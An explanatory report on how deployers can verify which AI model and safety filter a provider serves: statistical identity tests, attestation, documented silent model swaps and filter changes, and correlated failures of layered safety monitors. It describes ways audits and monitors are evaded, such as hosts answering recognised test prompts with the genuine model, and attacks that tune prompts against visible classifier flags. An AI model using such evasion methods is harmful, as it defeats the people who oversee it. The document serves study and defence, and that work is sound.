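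A statistical test compares behaviour instead. It needs a trusted reference, such as the published weights running on the tester's own computer. Because a model words its answers differently each time, the tester has to compare many answers from each side. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do it roughly as follows:

1. Choose some prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, and collect about ten completions of each from the reference.
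2. Collect the same number from the suspect endpoint, with the same settings.
3. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same character.
4. Calculate D = R + S − 2C, where R is the average count for two reference answers, S the average for two suspect answers, and C the average for one of each. If both sides run the same system, the three averages should be about equal and D close to zero. If R and S are 12 and C is 9, D is 6.
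5. Find out how large D gets by chance. One way is to shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recalculate D, and repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a D as large as the real one, the endpoint fails.

The main measure of such a test is its power, the chance that it detects a real difference. In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, median power was 77.4% at ten answers per prompt.

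Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies said were serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, and only two of the nine companies disclosed any technique that would alter the answers. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. He did the work at Stanford, and the team says it did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

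A failed test shows a difference, but the difference may be trivial. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, applied Gao's method to a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, and the model failed every time. Hugging Face was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When the team put the space back, the failure rate fell to 21%.

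A clinic that uses a closed model doesn't have the weights to compare against, but it can save a set of answers on the day of its safety test and compare later answers with them, as Gao and colleagues suggest. This can reveal that the system has changed since the test, but not whether the provider was serving the advertised model in the first place.

### Newer tests and the problem of honest differences

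The test by Zhu and colleagues needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. The tester generates 100 answers to the same prompt from the published weights (the reference model), scores each by how unlikely its words are under that model, and finds where the endpoint's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, these ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest over many prompts.

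Zhu and colleagues report the test's power averaged over every share of substituted traffic, from none to all. It was at least 0.86 for hidden prompts designed to break a model's safety training, 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit compression, and only 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit compression. The test could therefore easily miss mild compression.

A host could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. Mei and colleagues designed API-TAIL to catch this without flagging hosts that merely use different settings. It scores how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model. A host's settings tend to shift the scores of the whole batch, so the method first finds the single temperature that best cancels the shift. It then counts the answers that remain extremely unlikely. The team set the limit by running the real model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and choosing the strictest limit that all of them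 would nearly always pass. In one set-up, an endpoint failed if more than seven of its 200 answers remained extremely unlikely.

When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, API-TAIL detected the substitution 33% to 100% of the time across its four main comparisons. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints with no substitution. Held to the same standard on short answers, Gao's and Zhu's tests detected none of the substitution. But on long answers, API-TAIL almost never detected when the host mixed in the previous release of the same model, as served by the developer's own platform.

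AgentProv, the method from Wang and colleagues, compares models by the tools they choose rather than by their wording. It offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which one it picks. These choices differ between models and mostly stay the same when the system prompt changes. With 1,000 requests per model, AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of models in the main experiment. Wang and colleagues also ran 15 comparisons on five models whose weights had not changed, adding one of three harmless system prompts each time. AgentProv wrongly reported a different model in one comparison, Zhu's test in eight and Gao's in ten. Adding a system prompt of a single space made three of the five models fail Gao's test.

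For a closed model bought through a reseller, AgentProv can use the developer's official API as its reference. Wang and colleagues checked nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter this way, and all nine matched OpenAI's API. So the Gemini result doesn't mean that OpenRouter usually changes the models it passes on.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also needs only the official API. It uses questions about facts so obscure that each model has its own pattern of right and wrong answers, and keeps only those that the official model answers the same way every time. KBF caught all 155 substitutions that would make commercial sense and flagged none of 16 comparisons of a model with itself. When five endpoints that served the model they advertised were given instructions for medical triage, much as a clinic would give them, Gao's test flagged all five and KBF flagged none. On six resale platforms,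 KBF flagged seven of 28 endpoints, six of them sold as Claude models. One check of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 after the initial set-up.

| Test | Reference it needs | Detection | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Weights, or saved answers from the API | 77% median for compression and watermarks | 10 of 15 with added system prompts |
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | Strong for hidden jailbreak prompts, weak for 8-bit compression | 8 of 15 with added system prompts |
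| Mei and colleagues | Weights | 33% to 100% with a tenth of requests substituted | At most 6.9% on any of 26 honest endpoints |
| Wang and colleagues | Weights or official API | 630 of 630 pairs of models | 1 of 15 with added system prompts |
| Fang and colleagues | Official API | 155 of 155 substitutions | 0 of 16 |

These figures come from different experiments, and the people who invented a test usually ran the comparison that favoured it. Cai and colleagues point out that a host that recognises the test questions can answer them with the genuine model and send everything else to a cheaper one. Several newer methods therefore use prompts that look like ordinary traffic or that the tester can keep replacing.

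### Why the right model can still have the wrong filter

Wang and colleagues count a test's reaction to a hidden system prompt as a false alarm, because the weights are the same. That makes sense for a customer who suspects fraud, but a clinic might well want the alarm, since a changed system prompt can alter which requests a model refuses. This sensitivity counts against Gao's test in the table, but it is partly an advantage for the clinic.

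A changed filter is harder to notice because filters affect a small share of requests, and these tests mostly use Wikipedia passages, everyday chats, obscure facts and calendar bookings. If a provider weakened its self-harm filter and changed nothing else, every answer in such a test could stay the same. Published weights don't help either, because you can't tell from them what the provider's filter ought to block.

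Much of a model's caution may come from outside its weights. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested leading models on prompts about biological research, found that Anthropic's API refused far more often than any other provider's. Nearly all of its strict refusals carried the same safety-policy code, so the paper attributes them to the route customers use to reach the model rather than to the weights. If this inference from the pattern of refusals is right, a customer who confirmed only the weights would have missed the source of those refusals.

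To find out whether the filter still works, the clinic has to repeat its own safety test through the route its patients use. It should keep the answers along with the time, the route and the version the API reported. An identity test also helps when the clinic buys through a reseller or a little-known host. It is less useful when the clinic buys directly from the developer, because a changed filter or instruction is then more likely than a swapped model.

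### Cryptographic proof of what ran

In all these tests, the tester infers which system is running from its answers. Attestation would instead give the customer cryptographic proof of which program produced an answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a working version for filters, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*.

The team's filter runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the machine's other software cannot read or alter. When the filter program loads, the platform computes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone changes the program. After each answer, the platform signs a document containing this hash and a second hash, computed from the message and the answer. The user checks the signature with the platform's public key, then computes both hashes from the published program and the conversation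 and compares them with the signed ones. When the team altered the filter, the answer or the signed document, the check detected the change every time.

The protected version took 25% to 38% longer to run the filter and write an answer. It also needed a larger machine, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. That is 18.5 times as much, but only about $140 a month, so cost alone would not stop a clinic from using it.

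A bigger limitation is how little the proof covers. Llama Guard 3, the filter that Jin and colleagues used for harmful content, caught only 54% of the unsafe material in their test, and proving that it ran does not improve that rate. They warn against advertising the method as proof of safety. Their prototype also reached both its main model and Llama Guard through outside APIs, so the proof covers the program that called those APIs but not the models that answered. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which applies attestation to routers like OpenRouter, makes the general point that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". The hash is informative only if someone has audited the source code and can rebuild the identical program from it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the user also has to trust the hardware maker and needs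 an up-to-date list of approved software.

Intel, AMD and ARM already have versions of this hardware on the market, and cloud companies rent them out. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) presents a prototype for services that forward requests, and *AttestLLM* (2025) presents one that checks randomly chosen layers of a model running on the user's own device. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a different approach, SVIP, which turns a model's internal calculations into a signal that identifies the model behind each answer. Mathematical proofs that need no special hardware have been far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite one that took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image model.

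Attestation depends on the provider's cooperation, and it is not yet available to customers of closed models. The researcher who compared the two Gemini routes found no leading closed-model API that returned even a signed statement of which system had answered. Such a statement could list the route and the versions of the hidden instructions and the filter, and it would need no special hardware. It would expose accidental mix-ups, but the customer would still have to trust the provider to fill it in truthfully. A host can already run a model with published weights in protected hardware and sign each answer. The proof covers the whole served system only if the host also includes the instructions and the filter.

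## What is known about filters and models changing without notice?

In at least six publicly documented cases between May 2025 and June 2026, customers of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic lost the model they had chosen, got a different one, or got one that the company had quietly restricted. Customers discovered several of these cases themselves, often by reading logs after an application stopped working properly.

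The term "silent change" usually covers four kinds of case, which differ in ways that matter to a deployer. A provider can change a system and tell nobody. It can disclose a safeguard in a document but give no sign when the safeguard acts. It can make a mistake that it may not know about itself. A government can also order the change. A deployer who reads the provider's documents carefully would learn of a disclosed safeguard but not of a mistake, and no provider can guarantee that a government won't order a change.

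### A dated Gemini name that led to a newer model

In March 2025 Google offered a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro under the name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. In May it released a newer preview, dated 05-06, and began using it to answer requests for the March version. Developers had taken the date in the name to mean that the version would not change.

Google's API did report the swap, but in a field that few people were reading. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a paying customer who had requested the March model posted a response whose modelVersion field listed the May model. The customer had been getting truncated answers for a week and had spent hours looking for the fault in their own code.

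The redirect affected Google's Gemini API but apparently not Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform. Developers in the same thread checked this by sending requests to both dated names on Vertex with randomness set to the minimum. They compared the text, the token counts and the probabilities the model gave its words. The results were completely different, so the two names still led to separate models on Vertex. On the Gemini API, a third name marked "exp", for experimental, also kept leading to the March model until Google paused free access to it. The documentation suggested the opposite would happen, since Google had warned in March that it could swap an experimental model without prior notice.

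The best-known harm involved software for survivors of sexual violence. Jack Darcy, a developer in Brisbane, was building tools that turn a survivor's account into a structured report for the police, a lawyer or a therapist. According to Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support*, he said therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used the tools, and that the model had begun refusing during intake interviews. A second app, for people with post-traumatic stress, told its users that their experiences were too explicit to process.

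*You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, the developer's post on Google's forum, blames the May model, and another developer's reply connects the failure to the redirect. Neither names the model that the app was requesting, so the app may have moved to the May model in some way other than the redirect. The post describes refusals "even with every filter disabled". Google's adjustable filters are separate from the model's own training, so however the app changed models, a developer who turns the filters off has no guarantee that the next model will accept the same material.

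Google confirmed to the press that it knew of Darcy's report but did not explain the cause. According to the forum thread's title, a formal response came after eight days. In another thread, *Massive Regression*, a product manager for the Gemini API conceded that developers needed "sufficient heads up" before changes. The manager promised early notice of any switch and clear guidelines on the stability of model names.

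Google now publishes such guidelines. It gives at least two weeks' notice before deprecating a preview model. Model names ending in "latest" switch to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email. Stable models "usually don't change", and Google recommends them for most production apps. "Usually" allows for exceptions, and the guidelines cover models but not the filters around them.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

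In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system in ChatGPT that passes some messages to a stricter model. The technology news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI first described the idea in a blog post as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said it applied whenever a conversation turned to "sensitive or emotional topics", which covers far more conversations.

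The app switched models one message at a time without notifying the user, though Turley said people could find out by asking the model. Users worked out much of the rest, and one published a technical review which found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a variant called gpt-5-chat-safety, as did questions about the model's own persona or awareness. A second variant appeared to handle requests that might involve something illegal. OpenAI had announced the general idea but had not told people how widely it would apply or when a switch was happening.

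These reports concern the ChatGPT app, not the API, but the difference could mislead a deployer. Suppose someone at the clinic tests a few distressed messages in ChatGPT before choosing an OpenAI model. The careful answers may come from the stricter variant, while the clinic's own product would send the same messages to the ordinary model. The test would then make the clinic's assistant look safer than it is.

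### GPT-5.3-Codex requests answered by GPT-5.2

OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was unusually good at cybersecurity work, so the company added classifiers to watch for misuse. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 5, 2026) warned that the classifiers might affect developers who do security work. It did not mention that OpenAI would send flagged requests to an older, weaker model, GPT-5.2.

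*Ask HN* (2026) describes how a subscriber discovered this a week later. The subscriber had been using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, since the morning, and in the afternoon it became much slower and had a "very different feeling". The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that the model field in the response read gpt-5.2-2025-12-11.

A bug reportedly caused OpenAI's system to flag some users who had done nothing suspicious, and the company appears to have fixed it soon afterward. The bug made rerouting more common, but OpenAI had designed the system to reroute flagged requests. The subscriber later reported being rerouted again, even though they had verified their identity with the company, a step that was supposed to prevent rerouting.

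OpenAI's rule was different for deployers who used the API. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company as saying that it might temporarily revoke API access to the model after repeated suspicious activity, and that requests would then return an error with the code cyber_policy. Such an error can take down a product, but the deployer's software can detect it, whereas a weaker answer from a substitute model looks like any other answer.

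OpenAI said it planned to add notices throughout Codex to tell people when it was rerouting them to another model. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex displayed such a notice by late April, and the model field in the logs showed the substitute model's name.

### The invisible safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its launch post listed only the three areas where classifiers would visibly redirect requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The model's 319-page system card described a fourth safeguard that would act without users seeing it. This safeguard targeted requests for help developing frontier language models, such as work on large-scale training systems.

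*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, reproduces the passage describing the fourth safeguard. Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective by rewriting the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it ran (known as steering), or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Because Fable 5 would still produce the answer, a field naming the served model would presumably not have revealed the change.

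The system card disclosed this safeguard, and readers found it there within hours. But nobody could tell from an answer whether the safeguard was in effect, and a developer who read only the launch post would have seen a list of safeguards that seemed complete.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it used an invisible safeguard. The company said that "visible safeguards can be probed", so they have to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

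The essay on silent safeguards explains that automated attacks send many versions of a request and use each result to improve the next attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute had recently published one such attack, which adjusts its prompts according to whether Anthropic's classifiers flag them. An attacker who sees "this request was flagged" after each failure knows exactly which attempts have failed. If the model instead gives a slightly worse answer, or leaves a subtle bug in some code, it is much harder for the attacker to judge whether an attempt worked.

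This is an advantage, but the objections to invisibility are stronger. People who can't see a false positive can't report it, and according to the essay, such complaints led to much of the past improvement in Anthropic's classifiers. Outsiders also couldn't check the claim of "very few false positives". An invisible safeguard could grow in scope, and users would notice only that the model seemed to be getting worse. A further puzzle raised in the essay is why Anthropic, if silence protects better against attack, did not use it for biology and cybersecurity, where misuse is more dangerous.

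The more basic objection for a deployer is that Anthropic had designed this safeguard so that users could not tell when it was acting, which meant deployers could not re-check it. A company building tools for machine-learning engineers could have tested Fable 5 thoroughly and still not known whether a poor result came from the model's limits or a deliberate restriction. The safeguard would almost certainly not have affected the clinic, but the clinic would have had to rely on Anthropic's word for that.

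Much of the public anger came from a second objection, that Anthropic should not withhold help with AI research at all, even openly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the researcher Jeremy Howard, who pointed out that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Willison was glad that the restriction would no longer be hidden but would have preferred Anthropic to drop it entirely.

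Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day of the release. It apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did in the other areas. API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned Fortune, which published Goldman's article, that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

A commenter on the essay soon encountered a fallback after asking Fable 5 to examine and repair some doubtful mathematics in a machine-learning paper. Anthropic's system switched to Opus 4.8, and the work was good enough that the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice. If an expert reading closely can't detect a fallback, a patient is very unlikely to.

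Making the safeguard visible was predicted to cause more mistaken refusals, but Anthropic's current guide for developers, *Refusals and fallback*, suggests that any increase didn't last. As of September 2026, the guide lists frontier model development among the categories in which Anthropic measures "low volumes of false positives", though that could partly be because few people send such requests.

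### Two models withdrawn on June 12, 2026

All customers lost access to Fable 5 three days after its release. The US government had issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals from using the model, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic said the only way to comply was to suspend access for every customer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the order reportedly followed a warning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed with the order. It has since resumed serving the model.

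Anthropic announced this change, but without the weeks of notice that deployers normally expect, and it could not have promised that much. A clinic that had built its assistant on Fable 5 would have needed a second model ready, and would have had to test that one too.

On the same day, OpenAI removed GPT-5.2 from the list of models in ChatGPT and moved existing conversations to equivalents based on GPT-5.5. Vaughan (2026), in *The GPT-5.3-Codex Countdown*, reports that OpenAI gave no advance notice and that its deprecations page had listed a shutdown date of August 10.

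The early removal affected the consumer app. In the API, OpenAI was due to stop accepting new requests for GPT-5.2 and two Codex models on June 30. GPT-5.2 had been the substitute for flagged Codex requests, so those requests would presumably go to another model after that date. A deployer who had tested the main model and its fallback in May would have had to repeat at least half the work by July, even if the main model stayed the same.

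### Have any filters silently become weaker?

In nearly all these cases the service became stricter, less capable or unavailable. This probably reflects who complains. Developers have good reason to post when their harmless requests suddenly fail, but attackers have no reason to report that a harmful request suddenly succeeds, and most honest users never send the kind of message that would reveal a weakened safeguard.

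The closest thing to a documented weakening is a change in the default settings of Google's adjustable filters. In July 2024, Google told developers that the filters would default to "Block some" for every category, which blocks content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. By November 2025, Google listed "Block none" as the default for newer stable models, except for content about elections and civic life. Google's current *Safety settings* page gives the default as "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

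Google documented these defaults, and a developer who chose a new model could have read them. But some applications changed models automatically. A copy of Google's changelog, *Google Gemini API*, shows that on September 24, 2024 the company moved the alias gemini-1.5-pro-latest to gemini-1.5-pro-002, one of the first versions with the weaker default. An application that used the alias and had never set a threshold would therefore apparently have switched from "Block some" to "Block none" that day, with no change to its code and fewer errors than before.

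According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the "Off" setting removes automatic blocking and returns no safety metadata. Under the new default, a deployer who had been watching the scores in that metadata for signs of drift would lose them.

Gemini models still have some safeguards. Firebase's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide from Google's platform for app developers, describes built-in protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation and dangerous weapons, that developers can't turn off. The adjustable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. A clinic can protect itself against a change of default by setting a threshold for each of these four categories in its own code, even if it wants the current default.

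No one can work out from the available evidence how often providers make silent changes. That would take a count of all silent changes, including those nobody noticed, to divide by the total number of changes or months of service. The public record contains only cases that somebody noticed, understood and wrote about, so the six known cases could be most of the total or a tiny part of it. The record is also skewed toward filters that block too much, because customers notice those sooner than filters that block too little. The cases prove that silent changes have happened at three major providers, but not that one provider is more reliable than another or that filters tighten more often than they loosen.

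Repeated testing can reveal changes that customers don't notice. A researcher who kept sending the same 100 requests to a single dated version of Gemini found that the number of harmful requests it accepted fell in June 2026.

### Guardrails that belong to the operating system

Some applications use a small model that comes with the phone or computer. In these cases, the maker of the operating system supplies the model, its guardrails and the updates to both.

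Apple opened its on-device model to developers in 2025 through the Foundation Models framework, which checks both the prompt and the answer and returns a guardrailViolation error if either fails. Phi Silica, Microsoft's on-device model for Copilot+ PCs, comes with content filters whose sensitivity developers can adjust. On Android, apps reach Google's Gemini Nano through AICore, a system service that also downloads and updates the model.

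An app normally can't stay on one version of Phi Silica or Apple's system model, as it can by using a dated model name in a cloud API. Windows Update delivers new versions of Phi Silica, and Apple's model changes with the operating system. Apple's adapters, small add-ons that specialise its model for one app, each work with only one version of the model, so developers have to train new ones when Apple changes it. This requirement is good evidence that the model changes, but it doesn't show whether any update has loosened or tightened the guardrails.

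Updates to on-device models also reach users at different times. When a cloud provider changes a filter, the clinic can test the new behaviour once and assume that most patients now get it. With an on-device model, some patients will have this month's update and others will still be on last year's system, so a test on one phone covers only one of those versions. The clinic can run its test cases on a beta release of the operating system, keep an older device for comparison, and record the system version with every guardrail error. If it needs identical behaviour on every patient's device, it would do better to ship a model with published weights in its own app or use a cloud model with a pinned version.

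### The signals a deployer can watch

A deployer no longer has to rely on an application feeling slow or strange. Providers now offer several signals, though each one misses something.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pinned version | Nothing by itself, but it prevents routine upgrades | Redirected names, changed filters |
| Changelog and deprecations page | New releases and shutdown dates | Unlisted changes, early removals |
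| Served-model field | A different model answered | Hidden instructions, filters, a model restricted in place |
| Error code | The provider blocked a request or limited access | A filter that has become weaker |
| Refusal inside a successful response | A classifier declined the request, and often why | Refusals that the model writes as ordinary text |

The same model name can refer to different models. Google Cloud offers "auto-updated" aliases that always point to the newest stable model, which is convenient for a prototype but risky for a product that somebody has tested. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the model behind an alias for its specialist cybersecurity models can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved for the customer. Changelogs help with planned changes. Google, for example, gives October 5, 2026 as the shutdown date for a preview of one of its agents.

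Providers also report blocked requests in different ways. Google's newest interface returns an HTTP 400 error, a standard web code for a rejected request, when an adjustable filter blocks something. OpenAI uses the error code cyber_policy for its cybersecurity models, and customers whose data it does not retain can receive that error in the middle of an answer. OpenAI may also suspend access after repeated flags, as with its biology checks, but if the deployer attaches user identifiers, it may suspend only the user concerned.

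Refusals by Anthropic's classifiers are the easiest to overlook because the API returns HTTP 200, the code for success. The response gives "refusal" as its stop reason, usually with a category such as "bio" or "frontier_llm". If the classifier acts before the model has written anything, the content is empty. Ordinary monitoring software counts error codes, so it would record the service as healthy even if patients were seeing blank screens.

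A deployer can have Anthropic's API retry a declined request on another model. With the "default" option, Anthropic chooses the fallback according to the category and does not publish the routing for each model. The deployer doesn't have to maintain a list, but Anthropic can change the fallback without any change to the deployer's code. The deployer can instead name up to three fallback models. A clinic that has tested Opus 4.8 with its own cases should name it, because otherwise some of its patients may get answers from a model that nobody at the clinic has tried.

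The response then identifies the model that answered, but the software has to look in the right place:

1. In the simplest case, the top-level model field names the fallback, and a marker in the content shows where one model took over from the other.
2. If the app displays answers as the model writes them and the classifier acts partway through, the first event has already named the original model. The app has to read the marker, or the usage record at the end, to learn that a different model finished the answer.
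3. After a fallback, Anthropic's system may send later messages in that conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. No classifier has declined those messages, so there is no marker. Software that counts only markers would miss every one of them, although the model field and the usage record still name the substitute.

Fallback applies only when a classifier declines a request. If the original model is overloaded or returns a server error, Anthropic passes the error on, so fallback would probably not have helped anyone during the suspension of Fable 5. If the fallback model is overloaded, the patient gets the original refusal.

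The clinic could collect most of these signals with very little code. For each request, it would save the model name it asked for, the model name that came back, the stop reason or error code, and the date. An alert when the two names differ would have exposed the Gemini redirect on the first day, provided it ignored harmless differences such as an alias resolving to its dated version. A weekly chart of refusals would show a filter becoming stricter. It might also show one becoming weaker, but only if enough people had been sending requests that the filter used to block. A clinic whose patients mostly ask about appointments may see almost no refusals in any week, whether or not the filter works, so it can only find out by sending some requests that the filter ought to block.

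## If the provider's filter misses something, will the deployer's filter miss it too?

Since a clinic can't easily tell whether the provider's filter still works, it may run its own as well. The usual argument for a second filter assumes that the two filters miss messages independently. If each misses 10% of harmful messages, only 1% would then get past both. Experiments have found this prediction about right for some pairs of safety layers and much too optimistic for others. It is badly wrong for pairs of language models, even from different companies, which is a problem for deployers because a second language model is often the easiest filter to add.

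### What correlation does to the multiplication

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that examine the same message:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. ρ is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same messages. When both layers miss 10%, the formula simplifies to 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of 0.4 therefore gives a joint miss rate of 4.6%, more than four times the 1% expected if the layers failed independently.

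The second filter is still useful in that case, since it catches 54% of what the first one misses, but the clinic would be wrong to expect 90%. This error grows with the number of layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing.

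### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

Software engineers faced this question decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, each extra one should make the system much more reliable.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, told not to discuss the project, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases. Twenty-three programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed.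 But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Some programs from different universities failed on the same inputs, and several students had made the same mistakes in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which should be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The students also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

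Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with AI agents instead of students. The new experiment used five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed.

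### Why separate work produces the same mistakes

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* credits Eckhardt and Lee with the standard explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 90% of harmful messages are easy, and each filter misses 5% of them. The other 10% are full of slang, and each filter misses 55% of those. Each filter then misses 10% of harmful messages overall. About 30% of the slang-filled messages and 0.25% of the easy ones get past both filters, which is 3.25% of all harmful messages. That is more than three times the 1% predicted by multiplying the filters' overall miss rates. This happens even if the filters fail independently on each type of message and share no code or training data.

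Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions developed by different methods, so different inputs may be difficult for each. Suppose slang is hard for one filter, very long messages are hard for the other, and no message is both. If the miss rates are the same as before, the joint miss rate is 0.75%, which is lower than multiplying the two filters' miss rates would give. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), gives a practical example. Aircraft carry instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles, so conditions that cause errors in one are less likely to cause errors in another.

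Safety engineers often use a simpler measure, the beta factor, which is the share of one layer's failures whose cause also disables the other layers. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines such common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". If two filters each miss 10% of the messages they should block and beta is 30%, both miss 3% because of shared causes. Each filter independently misses another 7%, so both miss about 7% × 7%, or 0.5%, by coincidence, for a total of about 3.5%. More layers of the same kind can reduce only the 0.5%. A message in Tamil might be such a shared cause for two filters that both learned mostly from English text.

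### One rule layer and four model judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. AI agents can delete a database or leak a password with a single command, so developers often check each command before it runs. Yang's experiment used 1,119 written examples of agent actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block, 180 called only for a warning, and 379 were harmless.

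Five safety layers examined every action. One was a set of 174 rules, part of Yang's own AgentTrust software, that search the text for suspicious patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus sizes of Anthropic's Claude. The results for the rules and the Claude models were:

| Pair | Miss rate of each | Predicted joint miss rate | Observed joint miss rate | Equivalent independent layers |
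| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Rules and Haiku | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.94 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4%, 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.13 |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 7.7% | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% | 1.21 |

Opus missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. The rules caught 52 of those and Haiku caught 30, although Haiku was more accurate than the rules when each was used alone.

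The last column answers the question of how many independent layers would let through as much as the real pair did. Yang calculates it as

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5%, so g is 0.105, and their joint miss rate is 0.052. The result is n = −2.96 ÷ −2.25, or about 1.3. A developer who runs both models pays for two layers and gets the protection of about one and a third. For the rules and Opus, g is 0.119 and n is −4.38 ÷ −2.13, or about 2.1.

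Two layers that miss exactly the same actions score 1. If one layer is more accurate than the other, the minimum possible score is higher. For the six pairs in the table, the minimum is between 1.00 and 1.12.

These results don't prove that rules and judges fail independently. The data did not pass the formal test of independence Yang had planned, so Yang can conclude only that the experiment detected no correlation. Only seven actions got past both the rules and Opus, and the plausible range for their score runs from 1.7 to 2.5. The gap between rule pairs and judge pairs is clear only when Yang combines all three sets of examples. In the largest set alone, a rule layer with a judge was worth 1.7 to 1.8 layers and two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.5, but the margins of error overlapped. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*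 that no experiment can justify assuming independence at extremely high levels of reliability.

Yang also encountered the silent model changes that trouble deployers. The experiment requested Claude Opus 5, but the older Opus 4.8 handled 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the switch was visible only in the served-model field. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one set of examples and 32% in another, so a tester who hadn't logged that field could have mistaken a change of model for a difference between the sets. The rules showed no detectable correlation with either version.

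### Accuracy alone does not predict what a layer adds

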